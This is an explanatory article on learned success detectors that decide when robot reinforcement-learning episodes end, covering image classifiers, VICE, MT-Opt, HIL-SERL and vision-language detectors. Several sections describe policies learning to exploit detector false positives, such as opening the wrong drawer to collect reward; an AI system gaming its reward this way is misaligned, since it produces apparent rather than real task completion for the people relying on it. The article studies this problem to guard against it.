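# Learned success detectors that decide when an agent's task is complete

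## What a success detector does and how it ends an episode

A learned success detector is a model that judges from observations, usually camera images or screenshots, whether an agent has completed its task. Some detectors are classifiers trained on images of finished and unfinished attempts. Others are vision-language models, which can answer written questions about images. Researchers use detectors mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring a higher reward, a number that grades the result of its actions. On a physical robot, the detector often both supplies the reward and decides when an attempt ends. If it mistakenly reports success, it can reward the agent for an unfinished task and end the attempt before the agent can finish.

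### An attempt at opening a drawer

Suppose a robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet and has 300 steps to do it, where a step is one round of observing and acting. The simulated drawer episodes in *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies that train against learned visual rewards, are 300 steps long. At 30 steps a second, the control rate of the physical arm in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), the whole attempt would take ten seconds.

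The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Here it turns a camera image and the arm's joint positions into a small movement. An episode is one attempt, from the starting state (all drawers shut, arm at rest) to the stop. A person or a program then resets the scene. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step. In the simplest scheme, it is 1 on the step when the drawer counts as open and 0 on every other step.

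What the agent learns to maximise is the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 is worth about 0.37 at the start of the episode, and the same reward at step 200 is worth about 0.14. The robot therefore gets more discounted reward if it opens the drawer sooner.

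An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) point out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* that one can equally treat a terminal state as a state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. Either way, nothing after the terminal state adds to the return.

The 300-step limit also ends the episode, but whether it should count as a terminal state depends on its purpose. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that if the limit is part of the task, the policy should receive the remaining time as an input, because a half-open drawer looks the same on camera with 200 steps left as with two but calls for different actions. If the limit exists only to give the experimenter frequent resets and varied experience, the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received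 by continuing. With that correction, a simulated hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. When a success detector ends the episode, the algorithm normally treats that as a terminal state, with no future reward to add.

### The loop

With a detector in place, one step of training runs in this order:

1. The cameras record the scene.
2. The policy picks an action and the arm moves.
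3. The training program passes the new image or a short stretch of video to the detector, along with the instruction "open the middle drawer". The detector returns a score or a yes or no.
4. A stop rule turns that output into a decision, for instance by checking whether the probability of success exceeds a set threshold.
5. If the answer is no, the program pays the ordinary reward for the step and the loop starts again, unless step 300 has come.
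6. If the answer is yes, the program pays the reward for success, ends the episode and has the scene reset.

*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses the simple scheme on real hardware. When the detector detects success, the agent receives a reward of 1 for that step and the episode ends. Each task also has a maximum length.

Other recipes give a reward at every step. *Robometer* (2026) introduces a general-purpose reward model of the same name, which outputs a progress estimate between 0 and 1 and a probability of success. In its recipe for automatic training, as *CriticHack* describes it, the reward at each step is the progress estimate minus 1, and so never above zero, until the success probability passes 0.6. On that step the agent receives the progress estimate without the subtraction, and the episode ends. If the progress estimate hovers around 0.5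 and there is no discounting, 300 steps without success add up to −150 points, and stopping at step 100 saves the agent about 100 of them. The last step's reward is at most 1, so nearly all of the gain comes from ending the episode.

### The stop as a termination condition

Reinforcement learning had a general account of stopping long before anyone used a vision model to decide when to stop. Sutton and colleagues wanted agents to plan with whole courses of action, such as picking up an object, as easily as with single movements. They called each course of action an option and gave it three parts: a policy, an initiation set (the states in which the agent may start the option) and a termination condition, which assigns to every state a probability of stopping there. In an option for opening a door, for example, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The initiation set contains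 the states in which a door is present, and the termination condition is met when the door is open.

The drawer task can be described in the same way. The probability of stopping is 0 while the middle drawer is shut and 1 once it is open. It could also be 1 if the arm has knocked the cabinet over, since a termination condition, unlike a success detector, may cover abandonment as well as completion. In another of their examples, a mobile robot that docks with its charger stops either when it has docked or when it has left the region in which its policy applies.

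A termination condition that depends only on the current state cannot count steps, so it cannot time out. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allowed conditions that depend on everything that has happened since the option began. A detector that uses a single image cannot count steps either, which is one reason it is usually paired with a step cap.

A success detector estimates from pixels whether, for example, a drawer is open, and its estimate can be wrong. The termination condition in the options framework cannot be wrong in this way, because it is part of the option's definition.

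### Why learn the condition at all

A simulator stores the position of an object such as a drawer, so a line of code can check for success by comparing that position with a threshold, and nothing has to be estimated. The tasks in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) have tests of this kind. A bottle counts as lifted at a height of 0.25 metres, and a light bulb counts as screwed in after more than one full turn.

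Such tests become hard to write outside simulators and games. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons: a program may be unable to read the state of the world from images, and people may not agree on what counts as success (the paper's example is a request for an entertaining story). The drawer task mainly has the first problem, though someone still has to decide whether a three-centimetre gap counts as open.

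An engineer can put a sensor on the cabinet instead of relying on a camera. The real-world experiments in *SOLE-R1* (2026) use externally measured criteria, such as a drawer closed to within a tolerance, to establish ground-truth success (whether the robot completed the task). This is probably the best solution for a single drawer, but each new task needs another sensor and another rule. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give this growing effort as the main reason for replacing task-by-task rewards with one model that takes the instruction as input.

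A person could watch the robot and press a key when the drawer opens. This works for any task one can describe, but someone has to watch every episode in full. Human raters also sometimes disagree. When they did, Du and colleagues took the majority vote on success, and they set the moment of success at the median of the frames that raters had marked.

A fixed timer is simple to implement and doesn't need to judge whether the task is complete. But it supplies no reward, and if the drawer is open at step 90, the arm still has 210 steps to push it shut. The remaining option is to give the agent an extra "done" action to declare that it has finished. This needs no second model, but the declaration can't also trigger the reward without an outside check, because otherwise the agent would do best by declaring success on the first step.

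Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared three of these stopping methods, or near relatives of them, in a two-level robot system. A vision-language model plans and issues short commands, a second model moves the arms, and a termination condition decides when control returns to the planner. On long tasks in simulation, the system succeeded in 57.4% of trials with a success detector, 52.4% with an eight-second timer, and 43.5% when the planner estimated in advance how long each command would take. On tasks with indirect instructions ("put the sourest fruit in the bowl"), the figures were 80.9%, 72.6% and 72.3%. On short tasks, the detector scored about a point lower than the timer. Hu and colleagues suspect that the arm controller behaves too randomly for its timing to be predictable. Their detector had access to the simulator's internal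 state, "to make it as accurate as possible", so one that uses only camera images may improve less on the timer.

### The jobs a verdict can do

Suppose the detector returns "complete" at step 140. That output can trigger the reward and end the episode. If opening the drawer is only the first part of a longer plan, it can also move the planner from "open the middle drawer" to "pick up the cup". The detector can label stored data too. An engineer with ten thousand recorded attempts can run it over the videos, then keep the apparent successes as training data or count them to compare two policies.

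Stopping an episode, rewarding the agent and measuring success can be handled separately. When *CriticHack* applies Robometer's recipe to drawer episodes, the stop affects only the calculation of the return, and the simulated arm still runs for its full 300 steps. In *SOLE-R1*, a learned model provides the reward, while the success rate is based on ground-truth conditions that neither the policy nor the reward model can access during training. An episode counts as successful if the condition holds at any step, so a drawer that opened and then slid shut would still count.

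How harmful a detector's error is depends on how its verdict is used. One wrong label among thousands of stored videos may hardly matter, but if the detector wrongly reports that a drawer is open during a plan, the robot will try to pick up a cup from a closed drawer. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of errors on planning by deliberately corrupting their detector's verdicts at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10% the system did no worse. At the higher rates, false reports of completion cut performance drastically, probably because the planner moved on to a new command too early, while missed completions did moderate harm. Hu and colleagues caution that the test understates the harm from missed completions. They drew each error independently, so the next check had a good chance of correcting a missed completion, whereas a real detector that overlooks an open drawer in one image will tend to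 overlook it in the next.

A success detector has to be even more accurate when its score is used as a reward. Liang and colleagues argue that the more strongly a score is optimised, the more accurate it needs to be. Sorting finished attempts only requires ranking better ones above worse ones, while a reward has to remain accurate as a policy tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever scores well.

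### Four outcomes

A yes-or-no verdict on a task that is either done or not done can turn out in four ways.

| | The middle drawer is open | The middle drawer is not open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: complete | True positive. The robot has pulled the drawer out, and the episode ends with a reward it has earned. | False positive. The gripper is resting on the handle, or the top drawer is open instead. The episode ends with a reward all the same. |
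| Verdict: not complete | False negative. The arm hides the open drawer from the camera. The attempt continues, and the robot may push the drawer shut. | True negative. The drawer is shut and the attempt continues. |

The open top drawer is a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the requested action on an object other than the one named. Detectors seem to be especially prone to accepting these. *CriticHack* reports that, across 4,464 simulated drawer episodes, Robometer's success output at a threshold of 0.6 accepted 73.4% of real successes, 1.6% of ordinary failures and 89.4% of wrong-object failures. The episodes come from training runs with Robometer, so they are not a neutral sample of how robots fail, but they are the kind of attempt a detector has to judge in use. *Robometer* reports a similar problem with a rival model, RoboReward. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward frequently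 gave 5 out of 5, the score that counted as success, when the robot was handling something other than the requested bowl.

### Two problems

A false positive causes premature termination, meaning that the episode ends before the task is done. No later check can correct the mistake, as one may after a false negative, when the loop continues. The agent also receives the success reward, and discounting makes that reward worth more the earlier the episode stops. In the simple scheme above, a mistaken stop at step 50, with the gripper on the handle, is worth about 0.61 from the start of the episode, compared with 0.37 for actually opening the drawer at step 100. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports frequent false positives when an off-the-shelf vision-language model was the detector for a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The robot learned a substantially weaker policy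 than it did with a manually defined success criterion.

The other problem is that policies can learn to look successful. Training strengthens whatever came before a reward, so if the detector wrongly judges an open top drawer as "complete", the policy will open the top drawer more often. Real skill can improve at the same time, which makes the fault harder to notice. Liang and colleagues cite *CriticHack*'s finding that optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward can raise both task success and wrong-object failures. The detector's error rate can then rise during training, even though the detector has not changed, because the policy produces more of the attempts that the detector misjudges.

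## Classifiers trained on examples of finished and unfinished states

The simplest success detector is an image classifier built for one task. An engineer collects camera frames of the finished and the unfinished task, labels them, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The method is older than vision-language models, and laboratories still use it on physical robots in 2026. Its weak point is that the network learns to reject only states that resemble the unfinished examples.

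### From labelled frames to a reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning system in which a person watches the robot and corrects it. Applied to the drawer task, a recipe like theirs runs as follows:

1. A person steers the arm by remote control while the cameras record. Luo and colleagues typically gather 200 frames of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes.
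2. The engineer gives each frame a label y, which is 1 if the middle drawer is open and 0 if it is not.
3. The network turns a frame into a single number z.
4. A sigmoid function squeezes z into a probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
5. The training program measures how far p is from y, adjusts the network to shrink the gap, and repeats this over many frames.
6. The engineer tests the classifier on frames held back from training, collects more frames of whatever kind it gets wrong, and trains it again.
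7. During reinforcement learning, the program runs the classifier on each new frame and converts p into a reward.

The network in step 3 is rarely trained from scratch. *PAKT* (2026), which trains a robot arm on four assembly tasks, starts with a small pretrained image network, ResNet-10, and trains only the layers on top. A few hundred frames can be enough to train those layers.

The usual measure of error in step 5 is the cross-entropy loss:

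L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms applies to each example. If the drawer is open (y = 1), the loss is −log p, and if it is shut, the loss is −log(1 − p). Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the drawer is open and 2.30 when it is shut, while a score of 0.99 on a shut drawer gives a loss of 4.61.

There are two common ways to carry out step 7. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) give the agent a reward of log p at every step, where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the task is finished. The reward is −4.6 when p is 0.01, −2.3 when p is 0.1 and −0.1 when p is 0.9, so it can rise gradually as the scene looks more finished. In practice, though, a network's output tends to jump from near 0 to near 1. Singh and colleagues smooth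 it by training on blends of two frames, with the labels blended in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% open-drawer image and 30% shut-drawer image gets the label 0.7.

The alternative is to threshold p, as *PAKT* does by giving a reward of 1 when p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets no guidance on the way to success, but the thresholded output can also end the episode, which a log-probability can't do without a further rule. Because log p is never above zero, using it as the reward at every step and ending the episode on success would mean that stopping early in itself increases the agent's total reward, as in Robometer's recipe.

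### What the negatives leave out

The cross-entropy loss counts only errors on the training frames. If every unfinished frame shows a shut drawer with the arm at rest, and every finished frame shows an open drawer with the gripper at the handle, the network can bring its loss close to zero by detecting a gripper at the handle. Held-out frames from the same recordings won't expose the mistake, because the shortcut works on them too. A hard negative would expose it. This is a failed example that closely resembles a success, such as a frame of the gripper resting on the handle of a shut drawer.

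*banana in pot hilserl*, a hobby-scale model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, documents a classifier that judges whether a robot has put a banana into a pot. The card lists 51 demonstrations, all successful, so the negatives had to come from the early part of each one. The first 55% of an episode's frames count as unfinished. Frames in the last 15% count as finished if the gripper has reopened. The training set leaves out the frames between 55% and 85%, when the arm is carrying the banana. If every demonstration ends with the banana in the pot, no training frame shows a banana that the robot has dropped beside it. The classifier may still reject that scene, but it wasn't trained to.

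Even a careful set of negatives becomes outdated, because a policy in training keeps producing new scenes. A person driving the arm produces fairly orderly frames, but a learning policy also produces frames in which the arm blocks the camera, the gripper holds the wrong handle, or the cabinet has turned a little. The classifier scores these frames too, and because its scores serve as rewards, training steers the policy toward the states it overestimates. Singh and colleagues conclude that only a set of negatives covering the entire state space, supplied up front, would prevent this. Nobody can supply such a set for camera images.

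### VICE adds the policy's own states

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents VICE, a method in which the user provides only examples of success. In each round, the program runs the current policy and records the states it visits. It then trains the classifier to separate the user's examples from those states, which serve as negatives, and updates the policy to score higher under the new classifier. If the policy reaches a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that pose appears among the next round's negatives and its score falls, so the policy loses the reward for it and has to try something else.

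The classifier has a special form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here s is a state and a is an action. D is the classifier's output for whether the pair came from the user's examples, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses that action in that state. The program can calculate π directly, so training only has to fit p, which estimates how likely the event "task complete" is.

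Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a goal three metres away, and pushing a cylinder to a target with a robot arm. The fixed classifier was trained on equal numbers of successes and negatives, and the negatives were states that a random policy had visited. A third agent received the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, when the aim was to reach the goal at least once.

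| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant on average finished farther from its goal than it had started. Random flailing near the start poorly represents the states a walking ant can reach, and the maze, where the fixed classifier did tolerably well, has far fewer ways to fail. More surprisingly, VICE beat the true signal on two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to shaping, because the learned score rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, while the true signal stays at 0 until the agent arrives.

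The paper also works out how to value a state when the agent never learns for certain whether the task is complete. For a task that has to succeed only once, the chance of success from a given state is

p + (1 − p) × (chance of success later)

If the classifier's output p is 0.3 and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding later, the total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When p is 0 or 1, this reduces to the usual setup in which the episode ends on success. The formula handles uncertain classifications better than a hard stop does, because later success still counts toward the total. But it doesn't protect against a confident false positive. If p is 0.99 when a drawer is still shut, later success is weighted by only 0.01, so the agent has almost no incentive to open the drawer.

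### Asking a person about the likeliest successes

VICE was impractical on a physical robot. Singh and colleagues report that it usually needed about 50,000 success examples when the observations were images, and that it needed millions of steps of experience because it discarded old data after each policy update. Their version keeps all past experience in a replay buffer and draws the classifier's negative examples from there. To make up for few success examples, it also asks a person for labels during training.

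At fixed intervals, the program picks the state with the highest success score among those the robot has visited since the last question, shows the image to the user, and asks whether the task is complete. Singh and colleagues found that the standard method, picking the state the classifier is least certain about, worked poorly. They wanted to remove false positives that a policy could exploit, and only high-scoring states can be false positives. The classifier learns to reject the state that was attracting the policy if the user says no, and gains another success example if the user says yes.

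They tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and sliding a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task started with 80 success images. The robot asked the user 25 questions during the mug task, 50 during the cloth task and 75 during the book task, so the user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. Training took about 90 minutes for the mug task, four hours for the cloth task and three hours for the book task. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

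| Task | Policy negatives and questions | Questions only | Policy negatives only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth over box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book onto shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

With only ten trials, the gap between 60% and 100% is four attempts. The fixed classifier never produced a policy that worked, which is harder to attribute to chance. On the mug and book tasks, neither remedy was reliable without the other. In simulation, with five runs per method, combining the remedies again worked best on the two harder tasks, opening a cabinet door and picking up a ball.

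The book task also shows why training a classifier can be better than comparing the scene with a single goal photograph. The shelf had several empty slots, and the examples covered more than one, so the robot learned to use the nearest.

### Real successes with the wrong label

Labeling every state the policy visits as a failure is nearly correct at the start, when the policy almost never succeeds. As the policy improves, more of those states are successes, but the training program still labels them as failures.

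One can work out how far this pulls the scores down. Take an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of user examples and policy states, and suppose it fits the data perfectly. Its score for a state is then

e / (e + v)

where e is how common the state is among the user's examples and v is how common it is among the policy's states. Suppose that open drawers look alike in both sets. When the drawer is open in 1% of the policy's states, an open drawer scores 0.99. At 50% it scores 0.67, and at 100% it scores 0.5, because the same images now appear equally often under both labels. A stop rule with a threshold of 0.85 would begin to reject open drawers once they made up about 18% of the policy's states. The detector would fail because the robot had learned the task.

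The form of VICE's classifier partly solves this problem. The agent's reward comes from p, which in theory settles at the true event probability even while the classifier's overall output D drifts towards one half. But that result holds at convergence, which a few hours of training on a robot may not reach. The replay buffer also reduces the problem, since old failures stay in it and keep the share of successes down. Asking the user questions doesn't remove the problem, because when the user confirms a success, the program adds the image to the positives but also keeps the same state in the buffer from which it draws negatives.

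VICE is better suited to providing rewards than to deciding when a task is complete, because its scores fall as the policy improves. The policy can still learn from these scores as long as they rank an open drawer above a shut one. But a stop rule compares the score with a fixed threshold, so it may miss a finished task once the scores have fallen.

### One detector for twelve tasks

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) still used human labels, but covered many tasks. Seven robot arms at Google learned 12 tasks, such as lifting a carrot or placing food in a particular section of a divided plate. A single network took the images and a code for the task, and returned the probability that the robot had completed that task.

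To start a new task, a user spent about 30 minutes recording pairs of short videos, one showing the finished outcome and the other showing failure, and changed the lighting, objects and background between pairs. Both videos in a pair shared the same hands, bins and clutter, so the detector couldn't use these to tell success from failure. The failures included near misses, such as an object lying beside the plate instead of on it. Once the robots began practising, they reached states that the detector misclassified. The team repeatedly labelled these images by hand and retrained the detector until it was reliable, ending up with about 5,000 labelled images per task.

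Sharing one detector across tasks also produced negative examples without extra labeling. A successful carrot lift is a failure at lifting a banana and a success at lifting any object, so one label could serve several tasks. These negatives directly address wrong-object failures because they show a competent lift of the wrong object.

The policy used a single over-the-shoulder camera view. People often couldn't tell from one image whether the task had succeeded, and more training couldn't have made up for the missing information, so the detector also used two side views.

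Kalashnikov and colleagues tested their detectors on images from one robot whose data they had excluded from training, which is a stricter test than setting aside a random fifth of the data. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 2% and false negative rates from 0% to 10%. Outcomes from other tasks produced more false positives. The detector for lifting the milk wrongly accepted 9% of them, and the one for placing an object in the plate's top left section accepted 8%.

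Low rates like these can still let in a fair number of failures when successes are rare. The test set for lifting the banana held 510 successes and 5,745 failures. With a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would accept about 500 real successes and 57 failures, so roughly one "success" in ten would be false. (The published rates are rounded, so this is only approximate.)

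In *MT-Opt*, an episode ends when the policy chooses a "terminate" action or reaches the step limit, and the detector uses only the final image to decide whether to reward it. A false positive therefore can't cut an attempt short, but it still rewards the wrong behaviour. Errors can also spread to other tasks, because the system runs the detector over stored episodes to decide which tasks each one can help to teach. The team used this method to find 11,200 successful sausage lifts among attempts to lift any object. A policy trained on successful sausage lifts and only 4,600 failures succeeded 3% of the time. One that also learned from relabelled failures on other tasks, many of them successful grasps of other objects, reached 39%.

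### HIL-SERL and its successors

HIL-SERL went back to one small classifier per task. The classifier uses images from a wrist camera, a side camera, or both, and gives a reward only when the task is complete. The tasks include pushing a memory card into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Luo and colleagues report 100% success on every task in their main results, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Policies that only imitated human data succeeded 29% of the time on the memory card and 2% on the timing belt.

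The classifier generally scores above 95% on its evaluation set. This is less reassuring if the evaluation frames have the same mix as the training frames, five failures to one success, because a classifier that always answered "not complete" would then score 83%. With that mix, a 95% score could mean missing 30% of successes or accepting 6% of failures, if all the errors fell on one side. The paper recommends collecting more examples of the cases where the classifier gives false positives or false negatives and adding them to the training data.

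HIL-SERL achieves perfect success rates with essentially the same fixed classifier that failed on all three of Singh and colleagues' tasks. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but human involvement is a likely one. HIL-SERL starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and an operator takes over when the policy gets stuck or heads somewhere undesirable. This keeps the robot near the states in the classifier's training data and gives the policy less time to find and repeat behavior that the classifier wrongly rewards. Cropping the images tightly and collecting cases the classifier misjudged probably helped too. If the operator's interventions did contribute, the results don't show that the same classifier would work without them.

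LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, includes a version of HIL-SERL in which the classifier also ends the episode. With the default settings in the library's guide, a score above 0.5 counts as success, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A single setting turns off the termination but keeps the reward. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient for a decision that the robot can't undo, and people who adapt the recipe tend to raise it. The banana classifier uses 0.7 and *PAKT* uses 0.85.

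Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, update the classifier during training. In HIL-SERL, the operator often notices that the classifier is wrong, but this correction is never used to update it. In EvoHIL, the operator confirms successes as they happen. Each confirmed frame becomes a positive example, and every other frame becomes a provisional negative. The agent receives the reward and the episode ends when either the operator confirms success or the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 on two frames in a row.

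If the classifier declares success and the operator says nothing, the frame still enters the training data as a failure. This keeps the classifier from confirming its own false positives, but it brings back the problem with VICE's negatives, since some unconfirmed frames are real successes that the operator missed or confirmed late. Zhang and colleagues state the bias openly. The chance that a frame carries a positive label is

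q × (chance that the task is complete)

where q is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If q is 0.6 everywhere, scores sink but a finished task still ranks above an unfinished one. If operators confirm less often in dim light, say, even the ranking can fail. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they consider false positives worse: a false positive ends the episode and corrupts the targets from which the agent later learns. They also limit the damage a bad update can do. A new classifier goes into use only if it passes a test on held-back frames, and then it replaces the old one gradually.

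The main evidence for updating the classifier comes from tests in which the scene changes. In a task where a small arm pushes a piece of candy, Zhang and colleagues altered the scene twice during 40,000 steps. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing scores 50%. The original, fixed classifier fell to about 46%, while the updated one dropped after each change, recovered, and finished at about 96%. These results somewhat overstate the updated classifier's performance, because the test frames came from the same growing pool of operator labels that it learned from, and each curve shows a single run. But the fixed classifier's fall to the level of guessing is too large for these limitations to explain.

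## Vision-language models asked whether the task is done

MT-Opt's shared network needed thousands of labelled images for each task it learned to judge. A vision-language model takes the task as text, together with one or more camera images, so an engineer can switch from detecting "open the middle drawer" to detecting "close the top drawer" by changing the text, without retraining the model. The reliability of the answer for the new task depends largely on the failures in the model's training data, and collections of robot recordings contain few failures.

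### From images to a verdict

A vision-language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. There are several ways to use this process to judge whether a task is done.

The simplest method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains the images and a question such as "Did the robot successfully open the middle drawer?", and the program checks whether the reply is yes or no. This works even with a commercial model that returns only text. However, the reply doesn't show how confident the model is. A model can answer "yes" whether it gives that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so a detector that is too lenient can't be made stricter by raising a threshold.

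If the program can read the token probabilities, it can use those instead. TOPReward, a method that *Robometer* includes in its comparisons, asks a model whether the recording completes the task and takes the log-probability of the token "true" as the reward. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, sets the scores of two tokens against each other. Leaving out two tiny correction terms, the probability of success is

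p = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₀/T) + e^(z₁/T))

where z₁ is the score for "true" and z₀ the score for "false". T is a temperature, a constant that Chen fits on validation data so that the probabilities match observed success rates. If "true" leads by 2 points, p is 0.88 with T at 1 and 0.90 with Chen's value of 0.9. With only two options, this is the same sigmoid function that the single-task classifiers use, applied to the difference between the scores.

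Image-text similarity provides a reward without asking the model a question. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a sentence, and training makes the lists similar for matching pairs. The reward is the scalar product of the two lists. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* gives VLM-RM and RoboCLIP as examples, and tests a version of RoboCLIP that compares a video of the attempt with a video of a demonstration. No particular score marks the task as done. A picture of a shut drawer may also score fairly high against the words "open drawer", since both concern drawers.

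Other methods have the model output a number. Generative Value Learning has it estimate a completion percentage for every frame, after shuffling the frames so the model can't assume that later ones show more progress. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to grade a whole attempt from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. People can easily check a grade, but someone still has to decide which grades count as success.

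The remaining method, used in Robometer, attaches a small extra network to the model's internal state and trains it to output a probability of success. This requires training data with success labels, but it provides an estimate for every frame without waiting for the model to write anything.

### SuccessVQA and its limits

Du and colleagues proposed the question-answering form in 2023 under the name SuccessVQA (VQA stands for visual question answering). They started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, an early vision-language model. The model is old by 2026 standards, but the design is still in use. The researchers cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames per clip, and asked "Did the robot successfully …?" The correct answer was yes if the clip ended in a successful frame. Training adjusted the layers that process images but not the language layers.

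Du and colleagues tested this in three settings: a simulated house where agents follow instructions that people wrote freely, such as "bring me the book from the living room"; a physical robot arm that inserts and removes gears of three sizes; and Ego4D, a collection of videos that people filmed from head height while doing everyday chores. In the house and gear settings, they compared their detector with ones that other engineers had built for that setting. For the gears, these were small image classifiers, one per task, much like those in HIL-SERL. The table gives balanced accuracy, shown as a range for the six gear tasks.

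| Test | Purpose-built detector | Tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| House, new episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| House, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| House, new agents and new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Gears, same camera | 97.3–99.1% | 82.1–96.0% |
| Gears, different camera | 50.9–85.8% | 75.9–91.0% |
| Gears, extra objects in view | 71.8–93.8% | 82.4–96.1% |

When tested with the camera used in training, the small classifiers beat Flamingo on every gear task, though that test included the training episodes, which inflates the scores of both. With a different camera, some of the classifiers did no better than guessing, while Flamingo lost less than ten points on every task. This is the main argument for using a large pretrained model. Its training covered many kinds of images, so a change of viewpoint affects it less.

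New tasks were much harder than new views. In the house, the score of 59.3% is better than chance but far below the roughly 88% that human raters reach. On Ego4D, the tuned model scored 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from new videos. Flamingo without tuning scored 50% on the new videos, no better than guessing, and four worked examples in the prompt raised this to 52%. Du and colleagues concluded that a detector needed tuning on data from its own setting, and that a model this large took too much computation to run easily while a robot is acting.

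*Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024), a small study from the following year, found the same problem between two robot datasets. Luo tuned the open model MiniGPT-4 to recognise when a UR5 arm had swept a cloth across a table. Balanced accuracy was 95% when the model was trained on 25 recordings of that arm, but 52% when it was trained on 400 recordings from a different collection, Bridge, and none from the UR5. In the second case, it missed 94% of successes. Adding the Bridge recordings to the UR5 ones lowered accuracy to 90%. Rewording the instruction lowered accuracy by only one point, but altering the images, for example by rotating or blurring them, lowered it by twenty.

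Like the banana classifier, Luo's detector was trained without recordings of failures, using earlier images from successful recordings as its negative examples. Its low false positive rate (2% in the 25-recording test) therefore shows only that it could distinguish the start of a sweep from its end.

General models no longer perform near chance without tuning. In Chen's tests, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on recordings of one robot arm, given four images from each recording. Examples of failure are still scarce, and the current robot-specific models differ mainly in how they deal with that shortage.

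### RoboReward: successes edited into failures

Lee and colleagues began with Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Demonstrators nearly always succeed, so every recording gets a 5. A model trained only on these recordings could reach a perfect score by always answering 5, so they made failures out of the successes in two ways.

One way to create examples with lower grades is to keep the video and change the instruction. A vision-language model describes the recording in detail, and language models then propose other instructions for which the same video would get a lower grade. If a robot has put a pepper into a pot on the stove, the video gets partial credit for the instruction to place the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move it, and a 1 for the instruction to clean the pot. A final check discards proposals that don't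 fit the video or the grade. MT-Opt similarly reused a successful carrot lift as a failed banana lift, but it took the other tasks from a fixed list.

The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. A drawer recording that stops when the gripper reaches the handle is an unfinished attempt at opening the drawer. The grades follow a fixed rubric:

| Grade | What the final state shows |
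|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small change, not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | The right place and intent, with one minor requirement missing |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Real failures came from RoboArena, a set of robot trials that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100. Together these sources provided 45,072 training examples. Lee and colleagues used them to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

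An experiment in simulation compared three models as rewards for the same learning algorithm. One predicted success, another predicted progress on a continuous scale, and the third predicted progress in five steps. Policies learned almost as quickly from either progress model as from the true reward, and clearly more slowly from the success model. Grades were therefore chosen over a yes or no, and the five-step scale was chosen because people grade more consistently on it than on a continuous scale.

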